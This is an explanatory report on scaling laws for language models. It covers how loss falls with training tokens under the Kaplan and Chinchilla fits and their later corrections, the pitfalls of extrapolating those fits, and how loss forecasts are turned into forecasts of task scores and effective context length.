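# Predicting language model abilities from training tokens: scaling laws and effective context length

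## What does a scaling law in tokens relate, and what is it asked to predict?

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a model's error to the resources used to train it. For language models, the error measures how badly the model predicts text, and the resources are the size of the model, the amount of text and the amount of computation. Researchers fit the equation to a series of small training runs, then extrapolate it to predict the error of a larger run before carrying it out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the error fell smoothly as these resources grew, with some of these trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Developers now use similar equations to decide how large a model to train and on how much text.

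Most people want to know what a model will be able to do, not just its prediction error. A law that forecasts error well may still forecast a particular ability badly or not at all.

### Tokens and loss

A language model reads text and gives a probability to every possible continuation. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and smaller amounts to other words. The model reads and predicts text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most tokens in English are whole words, but words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, the program that splits the text into tokens.

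Training needs no human labels because the text itself supplies the correct next token. At each position, the model receives the true preceding tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss at that position is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. The training algorithm averages this loss over many positions and adjusts the model to reduce the average. Because the logarithm is natural, the loss is measured in nats.

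If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5 at one position and 0.125 at the next, its losses are −ln 0.5 = 0.693 and −ln 0.125 = 2.079 nats, which average 1.386. Researchers often report the exponential of the average loss, called perplexity, which here is e^1.386 = 4. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of a model that assigns 0.25 to every correct token, which also has a perplexity of 4. The two models have the same average loss even though the first predicts one token much better than the other and the second predicts every token equally well.

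A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 50,257 tokens in Kaplan and colleagues' vocabulary would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss between these extremes is informative only when compared with another loss measured on the same test text with the same tokenizer, since a different tokenizer changes what the model has to predict at each step. Loss also depends on how much preceding text the model is given. Kaplan and colleagues averaged the loss over stretches of 1,024 tokens, so their figures measure prediction from at most a page or two of context.

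### Parameters, training tokens and compute

In scaling laws, N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens, and C is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on more than 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter.

The parameter count N depends on whether it includes the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left the table out because the curves came out cleaner without it. The choice hardly matters in a large model, but one of their smallest models, with two layers and a width of 128 (the model represents each token internally with 128 numbers), has about 6.4 million parameters in the embedding table and about 0.4 million elsewhere. A law fitted to small models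 can therefore change noticeably depending on whether the table is counted.

In this report, D counts every token processed in training, so a text used twice counts twice. Kaplan and colleagues instead used D for the size of the dataset. According to their published settings, a standard run processed about 131 billion tokens from a training set of about 22 billion, so it went through the text almost six times.

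Compute follows from N and D by counting operations. Nearly all the work in a language model consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of parameters. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, sets out the count as follows:

- In the forward pass, the model turns the input into a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2N operations.
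- In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how the loss would respond to small changes in the parameters. Each table of parameters now needs two multiplications as large as the forward one. One gives the gradient for the parameters themselves. The other gives the gradient for the table's inputs, which the algorithm needs in order to continue to the layer before. That makes 4N operations.

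The total is 6N operations per token, and for a whole training run

C ≈ 6ND.

For Llama 3.1 405B this gives 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Some newer models, called mixture-of-experts models, use only some of their parameters for each token. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the research group's database of AI models, applies the rule to only these active parameters.

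The rule also leaves out compute that matters for long inputs. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to compare each token with the earlier tokens in the same sequence. The compute per token for these comparisons grows with the length of the sequence. How To Scale Your Model estimates that attention adds a fraction T/8w to the compute, where T is the sequence length in tokens and w is the width of the model. For a width of 8,192, attention adds under 2% at 1,024 tokens. At 65,536 tokens it takes as much compute as everything else together, and at 131,072 tokens it takes twice as much, which brings the total to about three times 6ND. Two runs with the same N and D can therefore need very different amounts of compute if one uses long sequences.

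### Power laws

The simplest scaling law in tokens has the form

L(D) = L∞ + A × D^(−α).

L is the loss, and L∞ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much text the model is trained on. A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to their training runs. The excess loss, L − L∞, is a power law in D, so multiplying D by a given factor shrinks it in the same proportion whatever the starting value of D.

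The exponent α determines how quickly the excess loss falls as training tokens increase. For language models it is small; Kaplan and colleagues, who used a form without a floor, put it at about 0.095 for tokens. If α is rounded to 0.1, doubling the training tokens multiplies the excess loss by 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93. Halving the excess takes ten doublings, or 1,024 times as much text. If the floor is 1.5 nats and a model's loss is 2.5, a thousandfold increase in text brings the loss to about 2.0.

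Moving the floor to the left-hand side and taking logarithms gives

log(L − L∞) = log A − α log D,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. This is why papers on scaling plot both axes logarithmically: if the small runs lie on a line, one can extend the line to the size of the large run and read off a forecast. The line is straight only after one subtracts the floor, and nobody observes the floor directly. Researchers have to estimate it together with the other constants, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, warns that an error in the floor can distort the exponent.

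Scaling laws are less general than the word "law" suggests. They summarise one family of experiments, and Zhao argues that they stay useful only while the architecture, data mix, tokenizer, training algorithm and evaluation method remain comparable from run to run. A law in D alone also assumes that the model is large enough to benefit from the extra text. Zhao lists several changes that can make a trend line bend after it has held for orders of magnitude, including running out of good data and a change in context length.

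### Stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and a token's effect on the model depends on the stage. The examples so far simplify this by treating training as one long run over one kind of text.

Pretraining comes first and usually uses most of the training tokens. The model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of web pages, books and code, which the developers cut into sequences, typically a few thousand tokens long. As Sebastian Raschka points out, the model cannot base a prediction on text in a different training sequence. A model trained only on sequences of 4,096 tokens has had no practice using text further back than that.

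Developers who want the model to handle long inputs therefore add a stage of long-context continued pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin describe continued pretraining as further training with the same loss, as if the new data were appended to the original data. In the long-context version, the sequences are longer, and developers may also adjust how the model encodes each token's position. Attention over long sequences takes a lot of compute, so training on them briefly at a late stage takes less compute than pretraining on them from the start.

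The model is then fine-tuned on examples of instructions with good responses, which still uses next-token loss but on a much smaller and more selective set of texts. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model writes its own responses and the training algorithm makes the better ones more likely, based on people's preferences or, for problems in mathematics or programming, an automatic check. This stage has no fixed next token to predict, so the loss in the equations above does not describe it.

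Most scaling laws in tokens cover only pretraining. They are a limited guide to the finished product because later stages can change what a model does without improving its general prediction of text. Raschka observes that instruction fine-tuning can make a model more useful in conversation without improving its perplexity on an unrelated pretraining corpus. The split between stages matters even more for long inputs, since two models may have the same total D and differ only in how many of those tokens came in long sequences.

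### Loss, score and threshold

Scaling laws most directly forecast average loss. Even small, weak models give usable measurements of it because it changes smoothly, every token of test text contributes to it, and the training algorithm is designed to reduce it.

Forecasting a task score from training tokens requires a second relation, from loss to score, which has errors of its own. MMLU, for example, is a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and the score is the share that a model answers correctly. This score depends on a few tokens, while the average loss includes all of them, many of which have nothing to do with the task. The loss may therefore fall because a model has become better at predicting common phrases, even if it has become no better at microeconomics.

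Developers often want to know how many tokens a model will need to reach a threshold, such as 80% on a given test. This requires working backwards from a score to a token count, which magnifies errors. Suppose that a score rises by two percentage points each time the training tokens double. A forecast that is four points too high, an acceptable error when predicting the score, then puts the crossing two doublings too early, and the developer will need four times as many tokens as planned. The threshold is also a human choice. Zhao notes that a thresholded measure can jump while the underlying loss declines smoothly, so a sudden pass doesn't necessarily mean that anything changed suddenly inside the model.

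Effective context length is a hard case for scaling laws in tokens. A model's context window is the longest input it accepts, whereas its effective context length is the longest input at which it still reaches a given score on a given task. The effective length can be much shorter than the window. Raschka explains that a developer can enlarge the window by changing a setting or rescaling the position encoding, but the model may still fail to find or combine the information in the longer input.

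Effective context length is defined by a task and a passing score, so forecasting it means predicting when a model will cross a threshold, which magnifies errors. The same model can have one effective length for finding a single fact and a much shorter one for combining evidence from distant passages, which is why benchmarks of effective length disagree. Average loss is of little help in forecasting it, because a model that ignored everything beyond the last few thousand tokens could still predict most words well and have a fairly low loss at any input length.

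## How does loss fall as a model is trained on more tokens?

Two equations dominate the literature on how loss falls as training tokens increase. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the first in 2020. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) fitted the second, which became the default. The two equations predict similar losses for a few billion tokens but quite different losses for the trillions that developers now use.

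### The first equations

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Their datasets ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. To measure the effect of data alone, they trained a model of about 700 million parameters on subsets of the text and ended each run when the loss on held-out text stopped falling, a practice called early stopping. The results fit the equation

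L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095.

The power law predicts a loss of about 4.05 nats for 22 million tokens and about 2.10 for 22 billion. Doubling the number of training tokens, D, multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.095), or 0.936, a cut of about 6%. Cutting the loss by 10% requires multiplying D by (1/0.9)^(1/0.095), or about three, and cutting it by another 10% requires tripling D again.

Because D here is the size of the dataset, the equation relates loss to the amount of distinct text available. For the effect of training longer, when fresh text is plentiful, Kaplan and colleagues fitted a separate learning-curve equation:

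L(N, S) = (6.5 × 10¹³ / N)^0.077 + (2,100 / S)^0.76.

S is the number of training steps. In each step, the model processes a batch of sequences and the training algorithm updates the parameters once. Because larger batches need fewer steps, the researchers converted S to the smallest number of steps that would reach the same loss. The first term is the loss that a model with N parameters would approach if it were trained indefinitely, and the second is the gap that remains after S steps. For a model with one billion parameters, the first term is 2.35, and the gap is 0.31 after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 100,000. The equation fits poorly at the very start of training, so the researchers left out the initial warm-up period.

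A third equation covers models of different sizes trained on datasets of different sizes:

L(N, D) = [(6.4 × 10¹³ / N)^(0.076/0.103) + 1.8 × 10¹³ / D]^0.103.

The constants differ a little from those in L(D) because the researchers fitted this equation to the whole grid of runs. When either N or D is very large, its term vanishes and the loss depends only on the other. In between, the scarcer resource limits the benefit of adding more of the other. With 22 billion tokens, going from 100 million to one billion parameters lowers the predicted loss from 2.77 to 2.37. With 220 million tokens, the same increase lowers it only from 3.28 to 3.22, because the larger model has too little text and begins to overfit, learning peculiarities of its training set that do not carry over to new text. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model eight times as large needs about five times as much text to avoid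 overfitting. Their fit was excellent except for the smallest datasets, of about 20 million tokens, where a pass through the data took only 40 updates.

### Adding a floor

In all of these equations, the predicted loss goes to zero as N and D grow without limit. This is impossible for real text because a sentence can usually continue in more than one way. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend had to level off eventually but saw no sign of this in their runs.

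Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They never went through the whole dataset once, so D in their work is both the number of tokens processed and, nearly enough, the amount of distinct text. They fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model that the group trained to test its conclusions. E is the irreducible loss, the loss of an ideal predictor of the text. The second term is the amount by which a perfectly trained model with N parameters would still fall short of that ideal. The third is the further shortfall that comes from training on a limited sample for a limited number of steps.

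Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the law gives

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

Doubling the tokens shrinks the last term from 0.163 to 0.134, which lowers the total loss by 1.5%, from 1.94 to 1.91. The 2020 equation for L(D) predicts a 6% fall for any doubling. With unlimited text, this model's loss would fall only to 1.77.

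Despite their different exponents, 0.095 and 0.28, the two equations can predict similar improvements from more tokens. For a very large model and 2.2 billion tokens, which is within the earlier study's range, the Chinchilla law gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.99 = 2.68, where 1.69 is the floor and 0.99 is the reducible part. Doubling the tokens then cuts the total by 6.5%, almost exactly the earlier figure. The two studies used different text and tokenizers, so their losses are not directly comparable, but the percentages show the effect of the floor. While the reducible part is large, a power law with a small exponent and no floor can closely match a steeper one that has a floor. The two diverge as the reducible part shrinks, and by 1.4 trillion tokens, a doubling cuts the Chinchilla total by only 1.6%.

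Leaving out the floor therefore distorts the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) warns that the fitted exponent can easily be less than half its proper value. Leaving out the floor also makes forecasts less accurate. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) tested this on Pythia, a public family of eight models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, by fitting curves to the five smallest models and predicting the loss of the other three. A power law without a floor predicted a loss 0.50 nats too low for the largest model. Adding a floor reduced the average error on the held-out models from about 22% to 6% for those trained on the standard dataset, and from 22% to 10% for those trained on a version with duplicate text removed.

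### The corrected constants

The published constants of the Chinchilla law were somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the fit. Lacking the original measurements, they recovered them from the position and colour of the points in a published graph. They recovered 245 runs and excluded five that had unusually high losses and very few tokens for their model size. Their refit changed the data term most.

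| | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |
| Predicted loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Part of that loss due to limited tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two causes. The original paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and because D is so large, this inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The program fitting the constants had also stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements look negligible. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this. The early stop also explained the paper's implausibly narrow uncertainty ranges, which Besiroglu and colleagues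 estimated would have required about 600,000 training runs.

The two sets of constants predict nearly the same loss for Chinchilla but different gains from more text. Unlimited tokens would lower its loss by 0.163 nats under the published constants and by less than half as much under the refit. It is hard to tell from runs of moderate size which prediction is right, because a higher floor with a steeper data term gives nearly the same losses as a lower floor with a shallower one. At 100 billion tokens, the floor and the data term add up to 2.00 nats under the unrounded original constants and 2.01 under the refit. The standard error of B is more than half of B itself because, similarly, a larger B can offset a larger β over the observed range. The reconstruction also adds some noise, since the colours in the graph give each loss only to within about 0.01.

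### Do parameters and tokens act separately?

The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for parameters and tokens, so doubling the tokens from 1.4 trillion to 2.8 trillion lowers the predicted loss by 0.029 nats whether the model has one billion parameters or a trillion. The joint equation of Kaplan and colleagues raises the sum of the two terms to a power, so the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model. Going from 220 million to 22 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by 0.51 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and by 0.85 nats for one with a billion.

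Mathematically, the difference lies in the mixed derivative ∂²L/∂N∂D, which measures how the value of extra tokens changes with model size. It is zero for any law that adds a function of N to a function of D. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, estimated it directly from a public grid of 404 training runs called Farseer, without assuming any scaling law. It was not zero anywhere on the grid and was mostly negative, which means that extra tokens helped larger models more. They proposed a law that combines the two earlier forms:

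L(N, D) = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E.

When k = 1 this is the Chinchilla law. When k is below 1, parameters and tokens reinforce each other as in the 2020 form, but α and β can still vary independently and there is still a floor. On Farseer and on a new grid of 134 runs, SK-Grid, the fitted k lay between 0.31 and 0.45. The researchers fitted both laws to part of each grid and predicted the remaining runs. The average errors, in per cent of the loss, were as follows:

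| Held-out runs | Farseer, Chinchilla law | Farseer, Skaling law | SK-Grid, Chinchilla law | SK-Grid, Skaling law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the fitted range | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| Larger models | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| More tokens | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.44 | 0.58 |
| Well beyond the range in both | 2.46 | 2.31 | 5.17 | 0.70 |

A 2% error on a loss of 2 nats is 0.04 nats, which is more than Chinchilla would have gained from twice as much text. The Chinchilla law was accurate in the middle of each grid but inaccurate at the corners, where models had very many or very few tokens for their size. An additive law should fail there if parameters and tokens interact. Extra constants alone don't seem to explain why modeling this interaction helps, since a rival law with nine constants did worse than the six-constant Skaling law in most of the tests.

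However, Skaling's advantage over the Chinchilla law varies between datasets. For the runs furthest outside the range, it was barely more accurate on Farseer, and its large improvement on SK-Grid was measured on only three runs. The two laws were about equally accurate on the original Chinchilla measurements and on a grid of models trained on code, where k was between about 0.77 and 0.90. How strongly parameters and tokens interact therefore appears to depend on the text and on how the models are built.

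The new law also makes the floor harder to interpret. On Farseer, the fitted E dropped from 0.45 under the Chinchilla law to 0.03 under Skaling. A small k makes the reducible loss fall more slowly at large scale, which has much the same effect on the curve as a higher floor, and none of the runs by Videau and colleagues was large enough for the loss to level off. They do not conclude from the low E that a perfect model could predict the text almost without error. A fitted E depends partly on the equation a researcher chooses, so it is a poor estimate of how predictable language is.

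### How far can a fit be extrapolated?

Kaplan and colleagues calculated a point beyond which their own equations contradict each other. They found that loss should fall as C^(−0.050) if developers always split compute, C, between parameters and tokens in the best way. They estimated that the number of tokens, D, grows only as C^0.26 under that split. But their equation for L(D) sets a lower limit on the loss for any given amount of text, and with text growing at that rate, the limit falls only as about C^(−0.03). Because the predicted loss falls faster than the limit, it eventually drops below it.

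"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) puts the crossing at roughly 10⁴ petaflop/s-days of compute (about 8.6 × 10²³ operations), 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, and warns that the numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way. The warning was justified, since repeating the calculation with the paper's rounded constants moves the crossing to about 10⁵ petaflop/s-days and 1.5 nats. The paper also conjectures that the crossing might mark the point where models have extracted all the reliable information in text, which would make 1.7 nats a rough estimate of text's irreducible loss. Llama 3.1 405B used about 40 times the compute of the paper's central estimate and 15 times the tokens. Its developers avoided the crossing as originally predicted by training on far more text than the paper's split of compute between model size and data recommended.

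Hoffmann and colleagues found a subtler departure from a straight line when they plotted the lowest loss reached at each level of compute. Lines fitted to the smallest, middle and largest thirds of the points had different slopes, so an extrapolation from very small models would have missed the trend among larger ones. Their main equation does not account for this curvature.

#### Noise in the small runs

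Even if the equation is right, errors in its constants make forecasts less accurate the further they extrapolate. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that an error in the exponent widens the forecast's uncertainty in proportion to the logarithm of the distance from the largest small-scale run, and that having to estimate the floor adds to that uncertainty. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that loss varies by about 0.02 nats between runs that differ only in their random starting point.

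Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested how well the laws predicted the loss of a model with 268 million. Accuracy depended most on hyperparameters, the settings such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. When they tried 4 or 16 random settings for each model size and kept the best, they could not find a usable law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A researcher who tunes little will therefore fit the curve to small-model losses that are too high by varying amounts.

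Good tuning did not make long-range forecasts reliable. The law held over about one order of magnitude in model size. When Lourie and colleagues repeated the fit with independent samples of 128 runs, the curves agreed near the data but spread apart further out, mostly because the estimates of the floor varied widely. They advise against choosing between two model designs by extrapolating both curves and picking the lower one. The survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a scaling law can cover, and most of the studies that reported their number of data points had used fewer than 50.

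#### Text and tokenizer

A fitted law depends on the text and tokenizer used. The tokenizer matters partly because it sets the units. If one tokenizer splits the same text into 20% more tokens than another, D rises by 20%, and a model that gives the whole text the same probability has a lower loss per token because the total loss is spread over more tokens. Kaplan and colleagues designed their joint equation to allow for such rescaling and stressed that constants like 5.4 × 10¹³ have no fundamental meaning.

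The loss curve can change with the test text or the training text. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher than on the kind of web text they had trained on, but the losses fell in parallel. Changes in the training text have larger effects. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared how loss on one text relates to loss on another across many models, and found that the training data shifted this relation substantially, while the tokenizer and the architecture made little difference.

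Researchers disagree about whether the text determines the exponent. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict it from two measurable properties of a dataset: how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens as they get further apart, and how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as the model sees more preceding text. Their formula has no adjustable constants, and it closely matched experiments on simple children's stories and Wikipedia articles. If they are right, each dataset has its own exponent, and a developer cannot reuse one from another study. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) derives an exponent of 1/3 from the way models turn scores into probabilities, without assuming any power law in the text. That value lies between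 the 0.28 that Hoffmann's group published for β and the 0.37 of the refit, so the Chinchilla data are consistent with it, but they offer only weak support because the estimates of β have moved so much. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, models trained to predict random walks on graphs produced power laws about as clean as those for natural text, which also suggests that power laws do not require anything peculiar to language.

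Loss is also harder to predict when training text is repeated or mixed. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out that the Chinchilla law assumes the model sees every token only once. When developers repeat text, each pass teaches the model less than the last, and later laws replace D with a smaller quantity called effective data. *InfoLaw* (2026) fitted a conventional power law to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on mixtures that varied in quality and repetition, and extended it to models of up to 7 billion. The predicted losses were too low, and the error grew with compute. A law that adjusted for quality and repetition stayed close to the measured losses.

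#### The learning-rate schedule

Plotting the loss after each billion tokens of a single training run gives the wrong scaling curve because of the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Developers usually raise the rate briefly at the start and then lower it gradually until the end of the run. Much of the final improvement comes as the rate falls. Halfway through a long run the rate is still high, so the loss is higher than it would be at the end of a run planned for half as many tokens.

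One of Hoffmann and colleagues' main criticisms of Kaplan and colleagues was that they had used the same learning rate schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all models. Losses taken from the middle of those runs made training on fewer tokens look less effective than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the length of the schedule to the number of training tokens, and found that a schedule more than 25% too long clearly worsened the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the choice of schedule was mostly irrelevant as long as the learning rate fell close to zero by the end, but they based this on tests with a model of 3 million parameters.

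Newer laws include the learning-rate schedule in the equation. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) explains that the Chinchilla law describes only the loss at the final step, whereas the later Momentum Law and Multi-Power Law use the whole sequence of learning rates to predict the loss throughout the run. Functional scaling laws measure progress by adding up the learning rates used so far instead of counting steps. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) refined this by using an effective learning rate, which relates the size of each update to the size of the parameters. With a 124-million-parameter model, the change reduced the typical error on held-out runs from 0.024 to 0.013, and the law also carried over to a training method absent from the fit. The evidence so far comes from this one small model. *From Spectra to Joint Schedules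 in LLM Pre-training* (2026) adds a theoretical reason for caution, arguing that an apparent power law may end once the model has exhausted a limited supply of slowly learned patterns, and that changing the schedule alone can alter the curve.

#### Runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters

Many developers train all their small models at the same number of tokens per parameter, often about 20. Such runs can show how loss falls along that one path, but they cannot show how much of the fall comes from parameters and how much from tokens. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, work out why. If every run has D = rN for some fixed ratio r, the Chinchilla law becomes

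L = E + A/N^α + B/(r^β N^β).

When α and β are equal, the last two terms merge into (A + B/r^α)/N^α. The data then determine only the sum A + B/r^α, so any A and B that give the same sum fit equally well.

Suppose both exponents are 0.35 and all runs use 20 tokens per parameter. The pairs A = 300, B = 2,000 and A = 650, B = 1,000 both give a combined coefficient of about 1,000, so both predict an excess loss of 0.71 nats for a model with one billion parameters. At 200 tokens per parameter, the first pair predicts 0.43 nats and the second 0.57. More runs at 20 tokens per parameter would not show which pair is right.

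In practice α and β are close but not equal, so the runs provide some information about the split, but very little. Kricheli and colleagues prove that the fit's sensitivity to noise, measured by its condition number, grows with the inverse square of the gap between the exponents. With the published values of 0.34 and 0.28, the gap is 0.06 and its inverse square is about 278. They prove corresponding results for three other laws, including the joint equation of 2020. The remedy is to vary the ratio of tokens to parameters widely. By their test, 20 runs divided between 20 and 400 tokens per parameter would be adequate. The original Chinchilla runs, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, also pass, but 13 of the 24 published designs they checked fail.

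A test of the theory used about 1,900 models trained on five collections of text. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other combined 10 model sizes with 12 dataset sizes, so the ratio varied freely. Four scaling laws were fitted to each design, and their predictions were compared on the same held-out runs. The laws fitted to the varied design predicted better in 97.3% of 1,500 comparisons, and their typical error was 0.156, compared with 0.237 for the fixed-ratio design. The laws fitted to the fixed-ratio design had matched their own training runs more closely, so their worse predictions could not be detected from the fit to the small runs.

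The 97.3% figure overstates the amount of evidence because the 1,500 comparisons come from only 50 combinations of text, law and training stage. The researchers fitted each combination 30 times with different random starts for the fitting program, and all the comparisons rely on one training run for each pair of N and D. The varied design had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations. It did less well when the researchers matched the number of runs exactly and looked only at fixed-ratio designs that failed their test, winning 68.5% of those comparisons under the Chinchilla law.

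The models were also tiny, with 5 million to 77 million parameters, and the main experiment used far fewer tokens per parameter than developers use. Kricheli and colleagues trained them all with one recipe, at sizes where Lourie's group found that results depend heavily on tuning. In a preliminary experiment with 10 to 15 tokens per parameter, the varied design won 19 of 30 comparisons, a result consistent with chance. Kricheli's group also reanalysed ten public collections of training runs, some with models above one billion parameters. Varied designs of equal size won 47% of the time on the five collections of fully trained models and 50% on all ten. Few of these collections allow a clean test, because at the larger sizes none contains a subset of fully trained runs with a wide enough spread of ratios. The algebra holds for models of any size, so runs at exactly one ratio remain a poor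 basis for predicting loss at another. No one has yet measured how much accuracy developers lose by using a handful of ratios at large scale.

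## Can a forecast of loss be turned into a forecast of a task score?

Researchers can often turn a forecast of loss into a usable forecast of a task score if small models already do better than chance on the task and the large model trains on the same mix of text as the small ones. The forecast often fails if either condition is not met.

### The two-step method

Researchers first predict the large model's loss from its parameter count N and number of training tokens D, usually with a Chinchilla law fitted to small models. They then plot each small model's score against its loss, fit a curve through the points, and read off the score at the predicted loss.

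In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a series of small models, which they call a ladder, to predict a larger model's task loss. Task loss measures how well a model predicts the correct answers to test questions, rather than its average loss on general text. For example, one question in HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, describes a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and offers four possible endings. The task loss for this question is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct ending, divided by the ending's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes makes the result less dependent on the tokenizer than dividing by tokens would.

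The second step uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = b + a / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

Acc is the share of questions the model answers correctly. At high loss it levels off at b, normally the score from guessing, and at low loss it approaches a + b. L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between the two, and k determines how steep the curve is. Bhagia and colleagues fitted separate constants for each task, using about 1,400 checkpoints, which are copies of the models saved during and at the end of training. They added an artificial point where zero loss gives a perfect score, because on some tasks the small models scored too low to reach the upper part of the curve.

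### From an error in loss to an error in tokens

Suppose a developer has settled on a model size and fitted the following equation for task loss:

L(D) = 0.60 + 0.40 × (D / 10¹¹)^(−0.3).

The loss is 1.00 after 100 billion tokens and 0.80 after a trillion. The test has four options per question, and the small models give the sigmoid

Acc(L) = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 0.80))).

The developer works backwards to find how many tokens a score of 70% requires. The sigmoid gives that score at a loss of 0.759, and the first equation gives that loss at 2.1 trillion tokens.

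Now suppose the true floor is 0.62 instead of 0.60, so the model's loss is always 0.02 higher than forecast. At these thresholds the error is less than 3% of the loss, about the same as in Bhagia and colleagues' loss forecasts on their best tasks.

| Threshold | Loss required | Tokens forecast | Tokens actually needed | Actual score at the forecast token count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.813 | 0.81 trillion | 1.13 trillion | 56% |
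| 70% | 0.759 | 2.1 trillion | 3.4 trillion | 66% |
| 80% | 0.699 | 10.6 trillion | 22.4 trillion | 77% |

The forecasts of the score are only three or four points too high, but the model needs 39% more tokens than planned to reach 60%, and more than twice as many to reach 80%. Solving the loss equation for D shows why:

D = 10¹¹ × (0.40 / (L − 0.60))^(1/0.3).

The number of tokens depends on the reducible loss, L − 0.60, which is only 0.099 at the 80% threshold. An error of 0.02 in the 0.60 floor is a fifth of that, and the exponent of 1/0.3, or about 3.3, magnifies the error further. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the floor, which is also the constant that small runs determine least well. Errors in the second step matter just as much. If the floor is right but the midpoint of the sigmoid is 0.78 instead of 0.80, the model needs exactly as many extra tokens as it would if the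 floor were 0.02 higher.

### Forecasts that worked

The best-known early forecast skipped the loss step. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss on its own internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made a separate forecast for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from models with at most a thousandth of the compute. For a group of problems, the forecast used the equation

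−mean of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k),

where the pass rate is the share of attempts at a problem that succeed, and α and k are positive constants.

The mean log pass rate behaves much like a loss. The probability that a model writes a given program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so minus the logarithm of that probability is the sum of the token losses. However, a forecast of the mean log pass rate does not give the ordinary score, which is the average pass rate. If a model solves one problem in 90% of attempts and another in 10%, its average pass rate is 50%, but the exponential of its mean log pass rate is 30%.

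OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that its forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. OpenAI registered these predictions before training finished, so it could not have adjusted the curve afterwards. But it did not disclose the model's size, data or compute, so outsiders could not check the forecast or express it in tokens.

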